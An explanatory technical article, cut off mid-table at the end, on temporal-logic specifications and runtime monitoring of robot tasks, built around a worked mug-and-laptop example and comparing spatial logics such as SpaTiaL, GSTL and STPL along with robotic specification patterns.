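# Temporal-logic specifications and runtime monitoring of robotic tasks: what formal specifications can and cannot guarantee

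## Robot tasks, formal specifications and monitors

A formal specification of a robot task is a statement, in a language with exact rules, of what has to be true while the robot works. With an ordinary instruction such as "Put the mug in the tray and keep it away from the laptop", two people who watched the same attempt could disagree about whether the robot followed it. Temporal logic, a family of logical languages with operators for "always" and "eventually", removes that kind of disagreement because a formula is either true or false for a complete record of what happened, and a program can work out which. A program that does this while the robot is still moving is called a monitor, and the practice is called runtime monitoring or runtime verification.

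Engineers also use temporal formulas to plan a robot's actions and to train its controller. Monitoring requires the least knowledge of the robot, because the monitoring program needs only a record of what the robot does, not how it decides what to do.

### The mug task and its trace

A robot arm carries a mug past an open laptop and sets it down in a tray. Sensors observe the scene once a second, from t = 0 to t = 5. The owner of the laptop has three requirements:

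- (a) the mug is inside the tray within 5 seconds;
- (b) the mug is never closer than 5 cm to the laptop;
- (c) the gripper stays closed until the mug is inside the tray.

One attempt produces these observations:

| t (s) | Mug to laptop (cm) | Margin of "mug inside tray" (cm) | Gripper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | -26 | closed |
| 1 | 12 | -18 | closed |
| 2 | 7 | -9 | closed |
| 3 | 6 | -3 | closed |
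| 4 | 9 | 1 | closed |
| 5 | 15 | 2 | open |

Each row is a state, meaning the values of the observed variables at one moment. The six rows in order form a trace, the sequence of states recorded during a run of the robot. Leucker and Schallhart (2008), in *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification*, point out that these recorded states usually contain only a few variables of interest. The table has no column for the tilt of the mug or the level of the coffee, so two identical rows could belong to different situations, and no formula over these columns can express that coffee has spilled.

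An atomic predicate is a basic statement that is true or false of a single state. The mug task needs three: *inside* (the mug is inside the tray), *clear* (the mug is at least 5 cm from the laptop) and *closed* (the gripper is closed). An atomic predicate's margin is a number that measures by how much the predicate holds or fails. It is zero or more when the predicate holds and negative when it fails. At t = 3 the margin of *inside* is -3 cm, so the predicate is false. At t = 4 the margin is 1 cm, so it is true. *Clear* is true in all six rows, and *closed* is true in every row but the last.

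### From predicates to formulas

A formula is an atomic predicate, or a combination of smaller formulas. The ordinary connectives "and", "or", "not" and "implies" combine statements about the same moment. Linear temporal logic (LTL) adds operators that relate one moment to later ones. Four of them are enough here, with p and q standing for any formulas:

- G p, "always p", is true at a step when p holds at that step and at every later one. Example: the mug always keeps its distance from the laptop.
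- F p, "eventually p", is true when p holds at that step or at some later one. Example: the mug eventually gets into the tray.
- X p, "next p", is true when p holds exactly one step later. Example: at the next observation the gripper is open.
- p U q, "p until q", is true when q holds now or at some later step, and p holds at every step before that. Example: the gripper stays closed until the mug is in the tray.

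A formula's truth value can change from one step of the trace to the next. "X not *closed*" is false at t = 3, since the gripper is still closed a second later, and true at t = 4. A formula without temporal operators concerns only the present step. The predicate *inside* alone would therefore require the mug to start in the tray, and the trace above would fail at t = 0 by 26 cm. The meaning of "next" depends on the sampling rate. It refers to one second ahead with one observation a second, but a tenth of a second ahead with ten, so changing the camera can change what the formula requires.

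Nesting the operators gives richer requirements. G(p → F q) is true when, every time p holds, q holds then or later, which is the usual way to write that every request gets an answer. G F p is true when p keeps recurring forever. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, use it for a robot that must visit two offices infinitely often while staying out of a conference room whenever the room is busy.

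The operators F and G come from tense logic, the logic of statements about the past and future. Pnueli adapted them for reasoning about programs in *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (1977). At the time, the usual test of correctness was whether a program halted with the right output, which is useless for an operating system that ought to keep running and answering requests. Pnueli listed programs that drive robots among the possible applications, but he drew all his examples from software and deliberately left aside whether a response comes within 10 milliseconds or 10 seconds. Ron Koymans's metric temporal logic (MTL) of 1990 added distances in time, so that a formula could contain a deadline. Signal temporal logic (STL) followed in 2004, for quantities that vary continuously, such as voltages. *Monitoring Properties of Analog and Mixed-Signal Circuits*, a later overview by STL's inventors,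 Maler and Ničković, describes it as MTL extended with numerical predicates. In one of its examples, a circuit's signal must drop below 1 in absolute value within 600 time units of a trigger and then stay there for at least 300. According to Manganaris and colleagues, roboticists first used these languages for controllers built on planning algorithms, optimisation and control theory, and more recently for learned policies, which are controllers whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than written rules. SpaTiaL, a specification language of 2023, combines the temporal operators with geometric relations between objects.

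The three requirements of the mug task become:

- (a) F[0,5] *inside*
- (b) G *clear*
- (c) *closed* U *inside*

The brackets in (a) set a time window, so *inside* must hold at some step from 0 to 5 seconds after the start. Without the window, an arm that delivered the mug an hour later would also comply.

Formula (a) holds if the margin is zero or more at some time in the window. The margin column first meets this condition at t = 4, where the margin is 1 cm, so (a) holds. The same trace would fail the stricter formula F[0,3] *inside*, because the largest margin up to t = 3 is -3 cm.

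The smallest distance is 6 cm, at t = 3, so (b) holds with 1 cm to spare. Here "always" means at all six recorded steps, assuming the task ends at t = 5. A reading of exactly 5 cm would also satisfy (b), since the owner ruled out only distances below 5 cm.

Property (c) holds because the gripper was closed at t = 0, 1, 2 and 3, which are all the steps before *inside* first holds at t = 4. The property doesn't restrict the gripper from t = 4 on, so the opening at t = 5 is not a violation. If the gripper had opened at t = 3, with the mug 3 cm short of the tray, (c) would have failed. It would also fail on a run in which the gripper never opened and the mug never arrived, because "until" in this logic requires its second part to become true at some step, which everyday English does not always require.

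A formula's exact meaning depends on how its operators are defined, and definitions of "until" differ slightly between logics. In Maler and Ničković's version of STL, the first part need not hold at the starting moment either. An arm that started with its gripper open and immediately closed it could satisfy their version of (c) but violate the one above.

### One run, or every run of a model

Leucker and Schallhart define a monitor as "a device that reads a finite trace and yields a certain verdict". An offline monitor reads a recorded trace after the run. An online monitor reads the trace as it grows and has to keep up with the robot, so it should update its verdict from each new state without rereading the whole trace.

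An online monitor needs more than two verdicts. At t = 2 the mug is 7 cm from the laptop and has never been closer than 5 cm, but calling (b) satisfied would be misleading because the next observation could violate it. Leucker and Schallhart therefore use three verdicts: "true" when every possible continuation of the trace satisfies the formula, "false" when none does, and "inconclusive" otherwise. In the mug task, all three requirements are inconclusive at t = 2. At t = 4 the monitor can report (a) and (c) as permanently satisfied, while (b) remains inconclusive until the task is over.

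Model checking is older than monitoring and can establish a much stronger conclusion, that every run a model permits satisfies the formula. The model consists of a set of states, the possible initial states, and the transitions between states. The standard method turns the negation of the formula into an automaton, a simple abstract machine that reads a sequence of states one by one and accepts or rejects it. This automaton accepts exactly the runs that violate the formula. For (b) it needs only two states, "no violation so far" and "violation". The checker runs the automaton alongside the model and searches for a run that the model permits and the automaton accepts. If there is none, every run of the model satisfies the formula. Otherwise, the checker returns the run it found as a counterexample, for instance a path on which the arm crosses a corner of the laptop.

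Model checking can require a very large search. If the table top is divided into 1,000 cells, the mug and the laptop can each occupy any cell, and the gripper can be open or closed, there are 1,000 × 1,000 × 2, or two million, states. Adding a second mug that can also occupy any cell raises the number to two billion. Specialists call this the state explosion problem. A monitor avoids it by considering a single sequence. In Leucker and Schallhart's complexity-theoretic terms, model checking has to decide whether one set of sequences is contained in another, whereas a monitor decides only whether a given sequence belongs to a set, which is often far easier.

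Model checking also requires a model of the system, and a proof covers only what the model describes. Suppose an engineer has proved (b) on a model in which the laptop stays where it is, and somebody then nudges the laptop 4 cm towards the path of the arm. The proof is still valid for the model, but the model no longer matches the table. A monitor that reads the measured distance needs no assumption about the laptop and would register the violation if the gap fell below 5 cm at an observation. Leucker and Schallhart recommend monitoring for such cases, where the surroundings matter and nobody has a precise description of them, and also as a check on the assumptions behind a proof. Because a monitor needs no model of the system, it can also watch a controller whose inner workings nobody understands, which is a large part of its appeal for learned policies.

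A monitor cannot guarantee anything about runs that have not happened. Maler and Ničković write that monitoring is incomplete and that it catches faults without guaranteeing that the system is correct. The alarm can also come too late. For example, a monitor for (b) that uses only the current distance raises its alarm when the mug is already too close. A monitor only detects faults, so another mechanism connected to it has to make the robot stop or swerve.

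### Verification and validation

Model checking and monitoring are both forms of verification, which checks that a system meets its specification. Validation checks that the specification is what people need. Under NASA's guidance for its systems engineers, verification checks a system against each "shall" statement in the requirements, while validation checks that it serves its intended purpose in its intended environment.

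In the mug task, a run can satisfy all three formulas without doing what the laptop's owner wanted, even if the logic has no fault. The arm could tip the mug on its side at t = 1, pour the coffee over the keyboard from 12 cm away, and deliver the empty mug on time, with the same distances, margins and gripper readings as in the table. Verification against the formulas would succeed, but the owner, who wrote (b) to protect the laptop, would not call the run a success. Adding a tilt sensor and a fourth formula would fix this gap, but someone would first have to notice it, and the three formulas do not reveal it.

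A monitor that reads all six rows reports "satisfied" for all three requirements. By the definitions above, this verdict is correct for the rows, but it doesn't establish that the real mug met the requirements. If the 6 cm measured at t = 3 is 2 cm too high, the true distance was 4 cm and (b) failed. There is also no measurement between t = 2 and t = 3. The distance changed by 8 cm during the first second, and at that rate it could have dropped from 7 cm to 2.5 cm and risen back to 6 cm before the next observation. The rows also don't cover later runs, when the laptop may be somewhere else and a different person may be reaching across the table. To decide whether the arm may keep working there, the owner needs assurance, which means justified confidence, backed by argument and evidence, that the system is acceptably safe in a stated use.

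## Object relations as measurable predicates

In the mug task's trace, the margin of "mug inside tray" at t = 3 is -3 cm. To compute that number, a program needs the shape and position of both objects and a rule that defines "inside" numerically. Pek, Schuppe and colleagues (2023) give such rules for about fifteen everyday relations in *SpaTiaL*, a language they designed for tasks such as setting a table, where success depends on where the objects are relative to each other, not on which robot moved them.

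### Footprints and signed distance

For every object and time step, SpaTiaL needs a footprint and an orientation vector. The footprint is the set of points that the object occupies, in two or three dimensions. The orientation vector is an arrow of length 1 that points the way the object faces. A perception module, such as a camera with object-recognition software, has to supply both. Footprints must be convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points of the footprint stays inside it, which is true of a rectangle but not of a banana.

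The positions below, in centimetres and seen from above, reproduce the distances and margins of the mug trace. The x-axis points right and the y-axis points away from the robot. The tray covers x from 40 to 70 and y from 0 to 26. The laptop covers x from 10 to 45 and y from 30 to 55. The mug is a square with 8 cm sides.

| t (s) | Mug, x | Mug, y | Margin of "mug left of tray" | Margin of "mug inside tray" |
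|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 to 22 | 2 to 10 | 18 | -26 |
| 1 | 22 to 30 | 10 to 18 | 10 | -18 |
| 2 | 31 to 39 | 15 to 23 | 1 | -9 |
| 3 | 37 to 45 | 16 to 24 | -5 | -3 |
| 4 | 41 to 49 | 13 to 21 | -9 | 1 |
| 5 | 42 to 50 | 7 to 15 | -10 | 2 |

Pek and colleagues start from two lengths. The distance d(A, B) is the length of the shortest shift that brings footprints A and B into contact, and it is zero if they already meet. The penetration depth pd(A, B) is the length of the shortest shift that separates them, and it is zero if they are already apart. The signed distance combines the two:

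sd(A, B) = d(A, B) - pd(A, B)

The signed distance, sd, is positive when the objects are apart, zero when they touch and negative when they overlap. At t = 3, the far edge of the mug is at y = 24 and the laptop begins at y = 30, so sd(mug, laptop) is 6 cm. The mug already overlaps the tray. Moving the mug 5 cm to the left would separate them, while moving it right, forwards or backwards would take at least 10 cm, so sd(mug, tray) is -5 cm.

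### From relations to margins

Pek and colleagues write each basic relation as "a quantity g is at most a constant c" and use c - g as the margin. The table gives the main results. The user chooses the thresholds ε and κ. "Min A" and "max A" are the smallest and largest x-coordinates of A.

| Relation | Holds when | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| A close to B | sd(A, B) ≤ ε | ε - sd(A, B) |
| A far from B | sd(A, B) > ε | sd(A, B) - ε |
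| A overlaps B | sd(A, B) ≤ 0 | -sd(A, B) |
| A touches B | -ε < sd(A, B) ≤ ε | smaller of ε - sd(A, B) and sd(A, B) + ε |
| A inside B | sd(p, B) ≤ 0 for every point p of A's outline | minus the largest sd(p, B) |
| A left of B | max A ≤ min B | min B - max A |
| A partly left of B | min A ≤ min B | min B - min A |
| A oriented like B | ecd(A, B) ≤ κ | κ - ecd(A, B) |

The predicate *clear* from the mug task is "mug far from laptop" with ε = 5 cm, so its margin at t = 3 is 6 - 5 = 1 cm. At exactly 5 cm, "close to" and "far from" both have a margin of zero. SpaTiaL counts a zero margin as satisfied, so a monitor that uses margins would accept both, although one is the negation of the other. Accepting "far from" at this distance is correct for requirement (b), which allows exactly 5 cm.

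The point of the mug that sticks out furthest determines the margin for "inside". For two rectangles, checking the corners is enough. At t = 3 the mug's right corners are inside the tray, but its left corners are at x = 37 and the tray starts at x = 40, so the margin is -3 cm. At t = 4 the left corners are at x = 41 and the right corners are deeper in, so the margin is 1 cm. The mug could then shift by up to 1 cm in any direction without leaving the tray.

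"Left of" compares the footprints' projections onto the x-axis. Each projection is an interval from the footprint's smallest to its largest x-coordinate, and A is left of B if A's interval ends at or before the start of B's. At t = 2 the mug's interval ends at 39 and the tray's begins at 40, so the margin is 1 cm. At t = 3 the mug's interval ends at 45, so the margin is 40 - 45 = -5 cm. The mug now straddles the tray's edge, so it is neither left of the tray nor inside it. "Partly left of", which compares only the left ends of the intervals, holds at t = 3 with a margin of 40 - 37 = 3 cm.

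Pek and colleagues define "right of" as "not left of", so any two objects whose intervals overlap by some length are each to the right of the other, and every object is to the right of itself. At t = 3, for example, "mug right of tray" holds with a margin of 5 cm because the mug is not entirely to the left of the tray, but "tray right of mug" also holds, with a margin of 33 cm. A user who wants the ordinary meaning of "mug right of tray" can write "tray left of mug" instead. "Above" has the same problem because they define it as "not below".

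Orientation depends on the angle θ between two arrows of length 1. The quantity ecd is half the squared length of the difference between the arrows. Pek and colleagues call it an approximation of the cosine distance, but for arrows of length 1 it equals 1 - cos θ exactly. It is 0 for arrows that point the same way, 1 at a right angle and 2 for opposite directions. If the mug's arrow points from its base to its rim and the formula compares it with a vertical arrow using κ = 0.06, the mug may tilt by almost 20 degrees. A mug lying on its side would have a margin of 0.06 - 1 = -0.94. Together with "always", this predicate would supply the missing formula against pouring coffee over the keyboard, but a view from above that gives only a compass direction for each object does not show the tilt.

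Users can join relations with "and", "or" and "not". "And" takes the smaller margin, "or" takes the larger, and "not" reverses the sign. If the mug tilts by 10 degrees at t = 4, "upright" has a unitless margin of about 0.045 and "inside" has a margin of 1 cm. With lengths in centimetres, the margin of "inside and upright" is 0.045, which comes from the tilt. If the engineer enters lengths in metres instead, the combined margin becomes 0.01, which comes from the position. The combined margin has the correct sign in both cases, but its size means little unless the engineer first scales the margins to be comparable.

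### Composed relations and virtual objects

C is between A and B along an axis if A comes before C and C comes before B. The margin is the smaller of the two gaps. If a bowl covers x from 0 to 10 cm, the mug at t = 2 is between the bowl and the tray with gaps of 21 cm and 1 cm, so the margin is 1 cm. The other axes don't affect the result, which would be the same if the bowl were on a shelf two metres behind the table. A specification writer who means "in the gap between them" has to add a condition on a second axis or a "close to" condition.

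A formula can settle an ambiguity without its user noticing. "The mug is closer to the tray than the laptop" can mean that the mug is closer to the tray than the laptop is, or that the mug is closer to the tray than to the laptop. SpaTiaL's formula has the first meaning. At t = 1 the mug is 10 cm from the tray and 12 cm from the laptop, while the laptop is 4 cm from the tray. The relation is therefore false by 6 cm, but it would be true by 2 cm under the second meaning.

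Relations can also compare an object with its own earlier footprint. Pek and colleagues define "moving right" as "the previous footprint is left of the current one". Since "left of" requires the two footprints not to overlap, the object has to move by at least its full width in a single step. The mug is 8 cm wide. It moves 9 cm to the right between t = 1 and t = 2, so the relation holds with a margin of 1 cm, but it moves only 6 cm to the right in the next second, so the relation fails by 2 cm. With ten observations a second, the relation would almost never hold. Using "partly left of" instead removes the dependence on width, but a mug at rest then has a margin of zero and counts as moving right.

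One of their experiments needed the rule that a plate must not move until an orange and some cookies are on it. They defined "moved" by checking whether the plate's current footprint lies inside its previous footprint, enlarged by 25 pixels to allow for camera noise. As printed, this condition is true when the plate has stayed where it was, so it needs a "not" in front of it to mean "moved". Even with that correction, the check misses slow drift. A plate that slides 20 pixels per frame at 30 frames a second travels 600 pixels in a second without ever exceeding the tolerance. Comparing each frame with the plate's original position would catch this.

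In SpaTiaL, a footprint can also belong to a phantom object, which is a region that a user draws to mark a goal or a forbidden area. In place of *clear*, the owner could draw a rectangle that extends 5 cm beyond the laptop on all sides and require that the mug never overlap it. This gives the same 1 cm margin at t = 3, but it is stricter at the corners, which are about 7 cm from the laptop's corners. The more serious difference is that a rectangle with fixed coordinates does not move when somebody nudges the laptop.

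Pek and colleagues also use enlarged footprints to represent uncertain positions. If the mug's position may be wrong by 1 cm, enlarging the mug by 1 cm lowers the margins of *clear* at t = 3 and *inside* at t = 4 from 1 cm to zero. This is cautious because it makes both predicates harder to satisfy, but it makes "overlaps" and "close to" easier to satisfy. At t = 2 the real mug is 1 cm short of the tray, but the enlarged mug touches it and the monitor would report an overlap. An engineer therefore has to decide for each predicate whether to enlarge or shrink the footprint.

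### Regions, graphs and changing sets of objects

SpaTiaL's approach of measuring everything is fairly recent, and an older tradition describes space without numbers. The eight-relation version of the region connection calculus (RCC-8), which comes from geographical information systems, assigns every pair of regions to one of eight cases. Two regions can be separate, touching from outside, partly overlapping or equal. In the other four cases, one region is inside the other. Either region can be the inner one, and it may or may not touch the outer one's edge. The mug and the tray are separate at t = 0, 1 and 2 and partly overlap at t = 3, after which the mug is inside the tray.

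RCC-8 treats the mug the same whether it is 18 cm or 1 cm from the tray, so it cannot express the 5 cm rule. It also cannot express "left" and "right", as Liu, Jiang and Lin (2020) point out in *A graph-based spatial temporal logic for knowledge representation and automated reasoning*. "Touching" requires a distance of exactly zero, which real measurements almost never produce, so SpaTiaL's version has a tolerance. However, RCC-8 allows reasoning without measurements. For example, if the mug is inside the tray and the tray is separate from the laptop, then the mug is separate from the laptop.

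Liu and colleagues restore direction in their graph-based spatial temporal logic (GSTL), which models the world as a layered graph. In a kitchen, the categories are "body part", "tool" and "material", and below them are individual things such as a hand, a cup and milk. The operators "parent" and "child" move between layers, and "neighbour" refers to objects in the same layer that are closer than a threshold. For direction, the logic treats objects as boxes and compares their intervals on each of three axes. Two intervals can be related in 13 ways, including "before", "overlaps" and "during", so two boxes can be related in 13 × 13 × 13, or 2,197, ways.

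GSTL defines "left" more narrowly than SpaTiaL does. In GSTL, one box must come before the other on the first axis, and their intervals must overlap on the other two. A mug that the arm is carrying well above the rim of the tray is therefore neither left nor right of the tray in GSTL, but it can be in SpaTiaL, where "left of" ignores height.

GSTL is meant to let a robot reason about what it knows, in particular whether a set of statements can all be true together. Liu and colleagues prove that an algorithm can always answer this question for GSTL. To make this possible, they keep the set of objects fixed and bar temporal operators from spatial terms. No such algorithm exists for an unrestricted combination of LTL with the region logic S4u, which is more expressive than RCC-8. Their proof replaces every spatial statement with an independent yes-or-no variable. That step alone does not rule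 out "cup left of plate" and "plate left of cup" both being true, so a planner needs extra rules for such cases. GSTL also evaluates statements only as true or false, without measuring by how much they hold or fail.

It is reasonable to assume a fixed set of objects in a kitchen drawer, but not on a road, where objects appear and disappear from one video frame to the next. Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues (2022), in *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles*, developed Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic (STPL) to specify requirements on the output of a car's perception system. STPL formulas can begin with "for every object in this frame" or "there is an object in this frame", and can record the time at which an object was selected. They can also include intersections and unions of regions and the areas of those regions. One requirement written in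 STPL is that every new object receives a class within a second and keeps it until the object disappears. In six frames of real driving video, covering 0.2 seconds, the class of the object with label 2 changes between "cyclist" and "pedestrian" four times, which violates the requirement.

Requirement (b) of the mug task covers only one laptop, so if a visitor puts down a second, G *clear* doesn't apply to it. With STPL's quantifiers, the requirement could be "always, every laptop in the frame is at least 5 cm from the mug", which would cover the second laptop too. Pek and colleagues do something similar in one experiment by comparing a pedestrian with "all other objects in the scene".

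A quantified rule about every laptop is automatically true in a frame without laptops, so it still holds when the camera loses sight of the only laptop and its position is unknown. The specification therefore needs a separate rule about detection. Hekmatnejad and colleagues formalise a suitable one, which requires each new object to still be present in the next two frames if those frames fall within one second.

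STPL also depends on stable labels. Hekmatnejad and colleagues assume that a tracking program gives each object a unique identifier, and they note that some objects in their sample are tracked incorrectly. The pedestrian with label 3 is at 522 pixels in the first frame and at 877 pixels in the next, 0.04 seconds later, while a pedestrian with label 4 is at 861 pixels in the first frame. The label has almost certainly passed from one person to another, so a formula about how "object 3" moves would compare two different people. STPL has no margins either, and checking its formulas can take a great deal of computation in the worst case, although Hekmatnejad and colleagues identify a large class of formulas that a program can check efficiently.

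For a table with a few known objects and a 5 cm rule, SpaTiaL is the most informative of these languages, because the others either cannot express the distance or report only whether the rule is met. Some spatio-temporal logics describe places instead of objects. For example, *Qualitative and Quantitative Monitoring of Spatio-Temporal Properties with SSTL* (Nenzi, Bortolussi and colleagues, 2018) uses "somewhere" and "surrounded by" over a fixed network of locations such as bike-sharing stations.

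### Hard cases: shape, height and viewpoint

SpaTiaL's users have to replace a non-convex object, such as a banana, with its convex hull (the smallest convex shape that contains it) or cut it into convex pieces. The hull fills in the hollow of the banana's curve, so a grape lying there counts as overlapping the banana. This errs on the side of caution when a rule requires objects to stay apart. Using the hull does not change the result of "banana inside tray" if the tray is convex, because a convex tray that contains the banana also contains its hull.

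Containers are harder to model because the hull of a cup with a handle includes the loop of the handle, so a sugar cube wedged in the handle would count as "inside the cup". Pek and colleagues suggest representing the cup by two cylinders, one for the inside and one for the outside, with three cuboids for the handle. The person writing the formula must then know to express "in the cup" as "inside the inner cylinder".

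Height causes errors even with simple shapes. Seen from above, a mug held 30 cm over the tray counts as inside it. Requirement (c) lets the gripper open as soon as *inside* holds, so an arm that dropped the mug from that height would satisfy all three requirements. Three-dimensional footprints remove this error but introduce another. A 10 cm tall mug standing in a tray with a 3 cm rim sticks out by 7 cm, so *inside* fails by 7 cm even on a perfect delivery. Testing whether the mug is inside a phantom box, which has the tray's floor as its base and is tall enough for the whole mug, gives the intended meaning. *NL2SpaTiaL* (2025), which translates instructions in ordinary language into SpaTiaL formulas, uses full three-dimensional positions and orientations.

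"Left" depends on an axis that somebody has to choose. For a person sitting opposite the robot, the x-axis points the other way. At t = 2, the mug is left of the tray by 1 cm for the robot, but for that person the same relation fails by 39 cm. A laptop also has its own left side, which turns with it. SpaTiaL lets users define several coordinate frames, but readers can't tell from a formula that just contains "left of" which frame its author meant.

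Camera motion can also reverse an object's apparent direction. In the driving video, a pedestrian walking left shifts right in the image because the camera is moving left faster. Even a sound notation can be used inconsistently. *Specification mining and automated task planning for autonomous robots* (Liu, Jiang and Lin, 2020) expresses "the fork is at the left of the plate" with the operator "right", since the plate is the fork's right-hand neighbour. The same list expresses "the cup is behind the plate" with the operator "behind", which by that convention would put the plate behind the cup.

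### What geometry cannot settle

Geometry is enough to determine how far apart two objects are, whether one contains the other, their order along a chosen axis, their alignment, and how far they have moved between two observations. Many ordinary words for handling objects involve more than geometry.

Liu and colleagues' table-setting example expresses holding ("the hand is grabbing a cup") by requiring that the cup is near the hand and in a certain direction from it. A hand hovering beside the cup also satisfies this. Adding a *closed* predicate for the gripper doesn't help much, because the gripper can close on air next to the cup. Force sensors in the fingers would give direct evidence of a grip. Without them, a monitor can use past motion. If the gripper and the cup have moved 8 cm together, the gripper is probably either carrying the cup or pushing it. If the cup is also off the table,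 pushing is ruled out.

"Supported by" means that one object bears another's weight. A mug that touches the floor of the tray while the gripper still holds it has the same geometry as a mug resting there, but only the resting mug is safe to release. Pek and colleagues describe an orange on a plate by requiring that the orange overlaps the plate and is "above" it. This condition is a useful sign that the orange has arrived, but an orange held just over the plate could also meet it. To confirm support, the robot has to measure forces, or open the gripper and observe whether the object stays.

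"Full of coffee" describes a mug's contents, not its spatial relation to other objects. Pek and colleagues acknowledge that their margins cover only spatial and temporal aspects, and that properties such as weight, colour and temperature need additional signals. These are easy to add to the language. If an empty mug weighs 300 g and a full one 550 g, "full" could mean a measured weight of at least 500 g, and the margin would be the weight minus 500 g. A mug full of water would also satisfy this predicate. To check that the mug contains coffee, the monitor needs a sensor that can distinguish coffee from water or a record of what somebody poured into the mug.

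When an object is hidden, the geometric relation still has a truth value, but the monitor lacks the data to compute it. Suppose the mug is 7 cm from the laptop at t = 2, the arm then blocks the camera for half a second, and the mug can move at up to 10 cm per second. By the end of that half second, the mug may be anywhere within 5 cm of its last known position, so its distance from the laptop is between 2 and 12 cm. The margin of *clear* is between -3 and 7 cm, so the verdict should be "unknown". None of the three languages for objects has this verdict built in. Pek and colleagues list occlusion and partial observability as future work, Liu and colleagues assume reliable detection and accurate tracking, and Hekmatnejad and colleagues assume for their formulas that the detector always detects objects.

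Pek and colleagues also deliberately left grasping and robot dynamics out of SpaTiaL so that the same specification can work for different robots. They concede that SpaTiaL has no way yet to detect specifications that make no sense dynamically. For example, "the mug is always 10 cm above the tray and the gripper is always open" is well formed, and a set of footprints can satisfy it at every step, but gravity makes it impossible to carry out.

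## Order, deadlines and what a finite run can settle

A geometric relation such as "mug inside tray" is true or false at a single row of the mug trace. Order and deadlines involve several rows, so they depend on the temporal operators. The exact definitions of these operators matter most near the end of a recording, where a formula may refer to a time after the recording ends.

### The operators on a finite trace

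Take a trace whose steps run from 0 to n, and let i be any of those steps. A trace satisfies a formula when the formula holds at step 0. The operators keep the meanings they had for the mug task, with "later" ending at step n:

- X p holds at i when there is a step i + 1 and p holds there.
- p U q holds at i when q holds at some step k, with i ≤ k ≤ n, and p holds at every step from i up to but not including k.
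- F q is short for "true U q", and G p is short for "not F not p".
- F[a,b] q and G[a,b] p look only at the steps between a and b seconds after i.

At t = 5 in the mug trace, "X *closed*" and "X not *closed*" are both false because there is no next step. G F *inside* also changes meaning when the trace is finite. On an infinite run, it means that the mug is in the tray infinitely often. On a finite trace, it means only that the mug is in the tray at the last step. At that step, F *inside* is true only if the mug is in the tray then, which also makes F *inside* true at every earlier step. A robot that has to keep visiting the kitchen and the office, specified as G F *kitchen* and G F *office*, would therefore have to be in both rooms at the last step.

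Pek and colleagues interpret SpaTiaL over finite traces and give each temporal formula a robustness value that combines the margins over time. F takes the largest margin and G takes the smallest. For p U q, a program computes the smallest of q's margin at step k and p's margins before k, repeats this for each possible k, and keeps the largest result. For "*clear* U *inside*" on the mug trace, the largest result comes from k = 4, where the smallest of 1, 15, 7, 2 and 1 gives a robustness of 1 cm.

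The printed definition of "until" swaps its two arguments. Read literally, it gives -26 cm for the same formula. It would also give -26 cm, the value at the starting moment, for "eventually *inside*", although the separate printed definition of F gives the correct 2 cm. Even with the arguments in the right order, the printed definition of "until" requires p to hold at step k as well. An arm that opened its gripper at the observation where the mug first counts as inside would satisfy requirement (c) as defined above but fail the printed version.

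### Sequences and "not before"

Robot tasks use a fairly small number of temporal patterns. In *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions*, Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues (2019) collected 245 ordinary-language requirements from robotics papers and condensed them into 22 patterns with template formulas. The patterns cover movement between places, avoidance and reactions to events. Together with variations added during the comparison, they could produce 1,154 of 1,251 existing formulas, which came mostly from robot development tools.

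| Requirement | Formula | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Reach A and B, in any order | F A and F B | Visit |
| Reach A, then B | F(A and F B) | Sequenced visit |
| Stay out of B until A has happened | (not B) U A | Past avoidance |
| After p, never enter A again | G(p → G not A) | Future avoidance |
| Answer every p at some point | G(p → F q) | Delayed reaction |
| Answer every p at the next step | G(p → X q) | Prompt reaction |
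| Keep returning to A and to B | G F A and G F B | Patrolling |
| Reach A within 5 seconds | F[0,5] A | none |
| Reach A within 5 seconds and stay for 1 second | F[0,5] G[0,1] A | none |

The last two rows have no pattern because the catalogue uses LTL and a branching-time logic, neither of which has time windows.

"Visit the kitchen and the office" has at least three readings, and three very short traces separate them:

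| Trace | F K and F O | F(K and F O) | F(K and F O), and (not O) U K |
|---|---|---|---|
| office, kitchen | true | false | false |
| office, kitchen, office | true | true | false |
| kitchen, office | true | true | true |

Joining two "eventually" formulas with "and" imposes no order. Nesting them requires an office visit after the kitchen, but still accepts a robot that also visited the office beforehand. Menghi and colleagues say an expert might well write the nested formula for "the kitchen and the office in order", and they correct it by adding the "until" shown in the last column.

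Nesting also allows both events to happen in the same step. A robot cannot be in two rooms at once, but an arm can push the mug into the tray with its gripper already open. The formula "F(*inside* and F not *closed*)" is meant to require that the gripper opens after the delivery, but a single state in which *inside* and "not *closed*" are both true satisfies it. Replacing the inner F with X F requires the second event to happen in a later step.

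A misplaced bracket can lose the order as well. Vasilopoulos, Kantaros and colleagues (2020), in *Reactive Planning for Mobile Manipulation Tasks in Unexplored Semantic Environments*, describe a task in which a robot grasps and releases object 1, then object 2, then object 3. In their formula, the part from object 2 onwards has this form:

F(grasp 2 and F release 2 and F(grasp 3 and F release 3))

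"Release 2" and "grasp 3" both have to come after "grasp 2", but the formula doesn't order them relative to each other, so a record in which the robot releases object 2 last also satisfies it. With only one gripper, the robot may be unable to produce such a record. Moving one bracket to get "F(release 2 and F(grasp 3 …))" would put the order into the formula. Vasilopoulos and colleagues also exclude negation from their formulas, so they cannot write "not before" or "never". They leave obstacle avoidance to the motion controller.

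Menghi and colleagues limit visits to a place by forbidding too long a chain of "here, and later here again". To allow at most three visits, they forbid a chain of four. But the formula counts observations, so a robot that stands in the kitchen for four observations breaks this limit, in less than half a second at ten observations a second. The remedy is to count departures, "in the kitchen now and not in the kitchen next", as Menghi and colleagues do in a variation on one of their patrolling patterns.

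The formula for the catalogue's "fair visit" pattern does not match the pattern's description. Under the description, the numbers of visits to different places may differ by at most one. The formula requires the robot to visit each place at least once and not to return to a place before visiting the next one on a circular list. If the list is kitchen, office, laboratory, the route "kitchen, office, kitchen, laboratory, office, kitchen" satisfies the formula, but it visits the kitchen three times, the office twice and the laboratory once, so it is not fair by the description. The formula also rejects the catalogue's own example of a fair route, because that route returns to the first place before reaching the second.

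### When the awaited event never comes

The "until" defined above is the strong version, which requires q to happen. The weak version, p W q, is also true when p simply holds to the end. In other words, p W q means "p U q, or G p". People sometimes mean something weaker still, namely that p held until q if q happened at all. The three readings of requirement (c) differ only when the mug never arrives:

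| Run | *closed* U *inside* | *closed* W *inside* | F *inside* → (*closed* U *inside*) |
|---|---|---|---|
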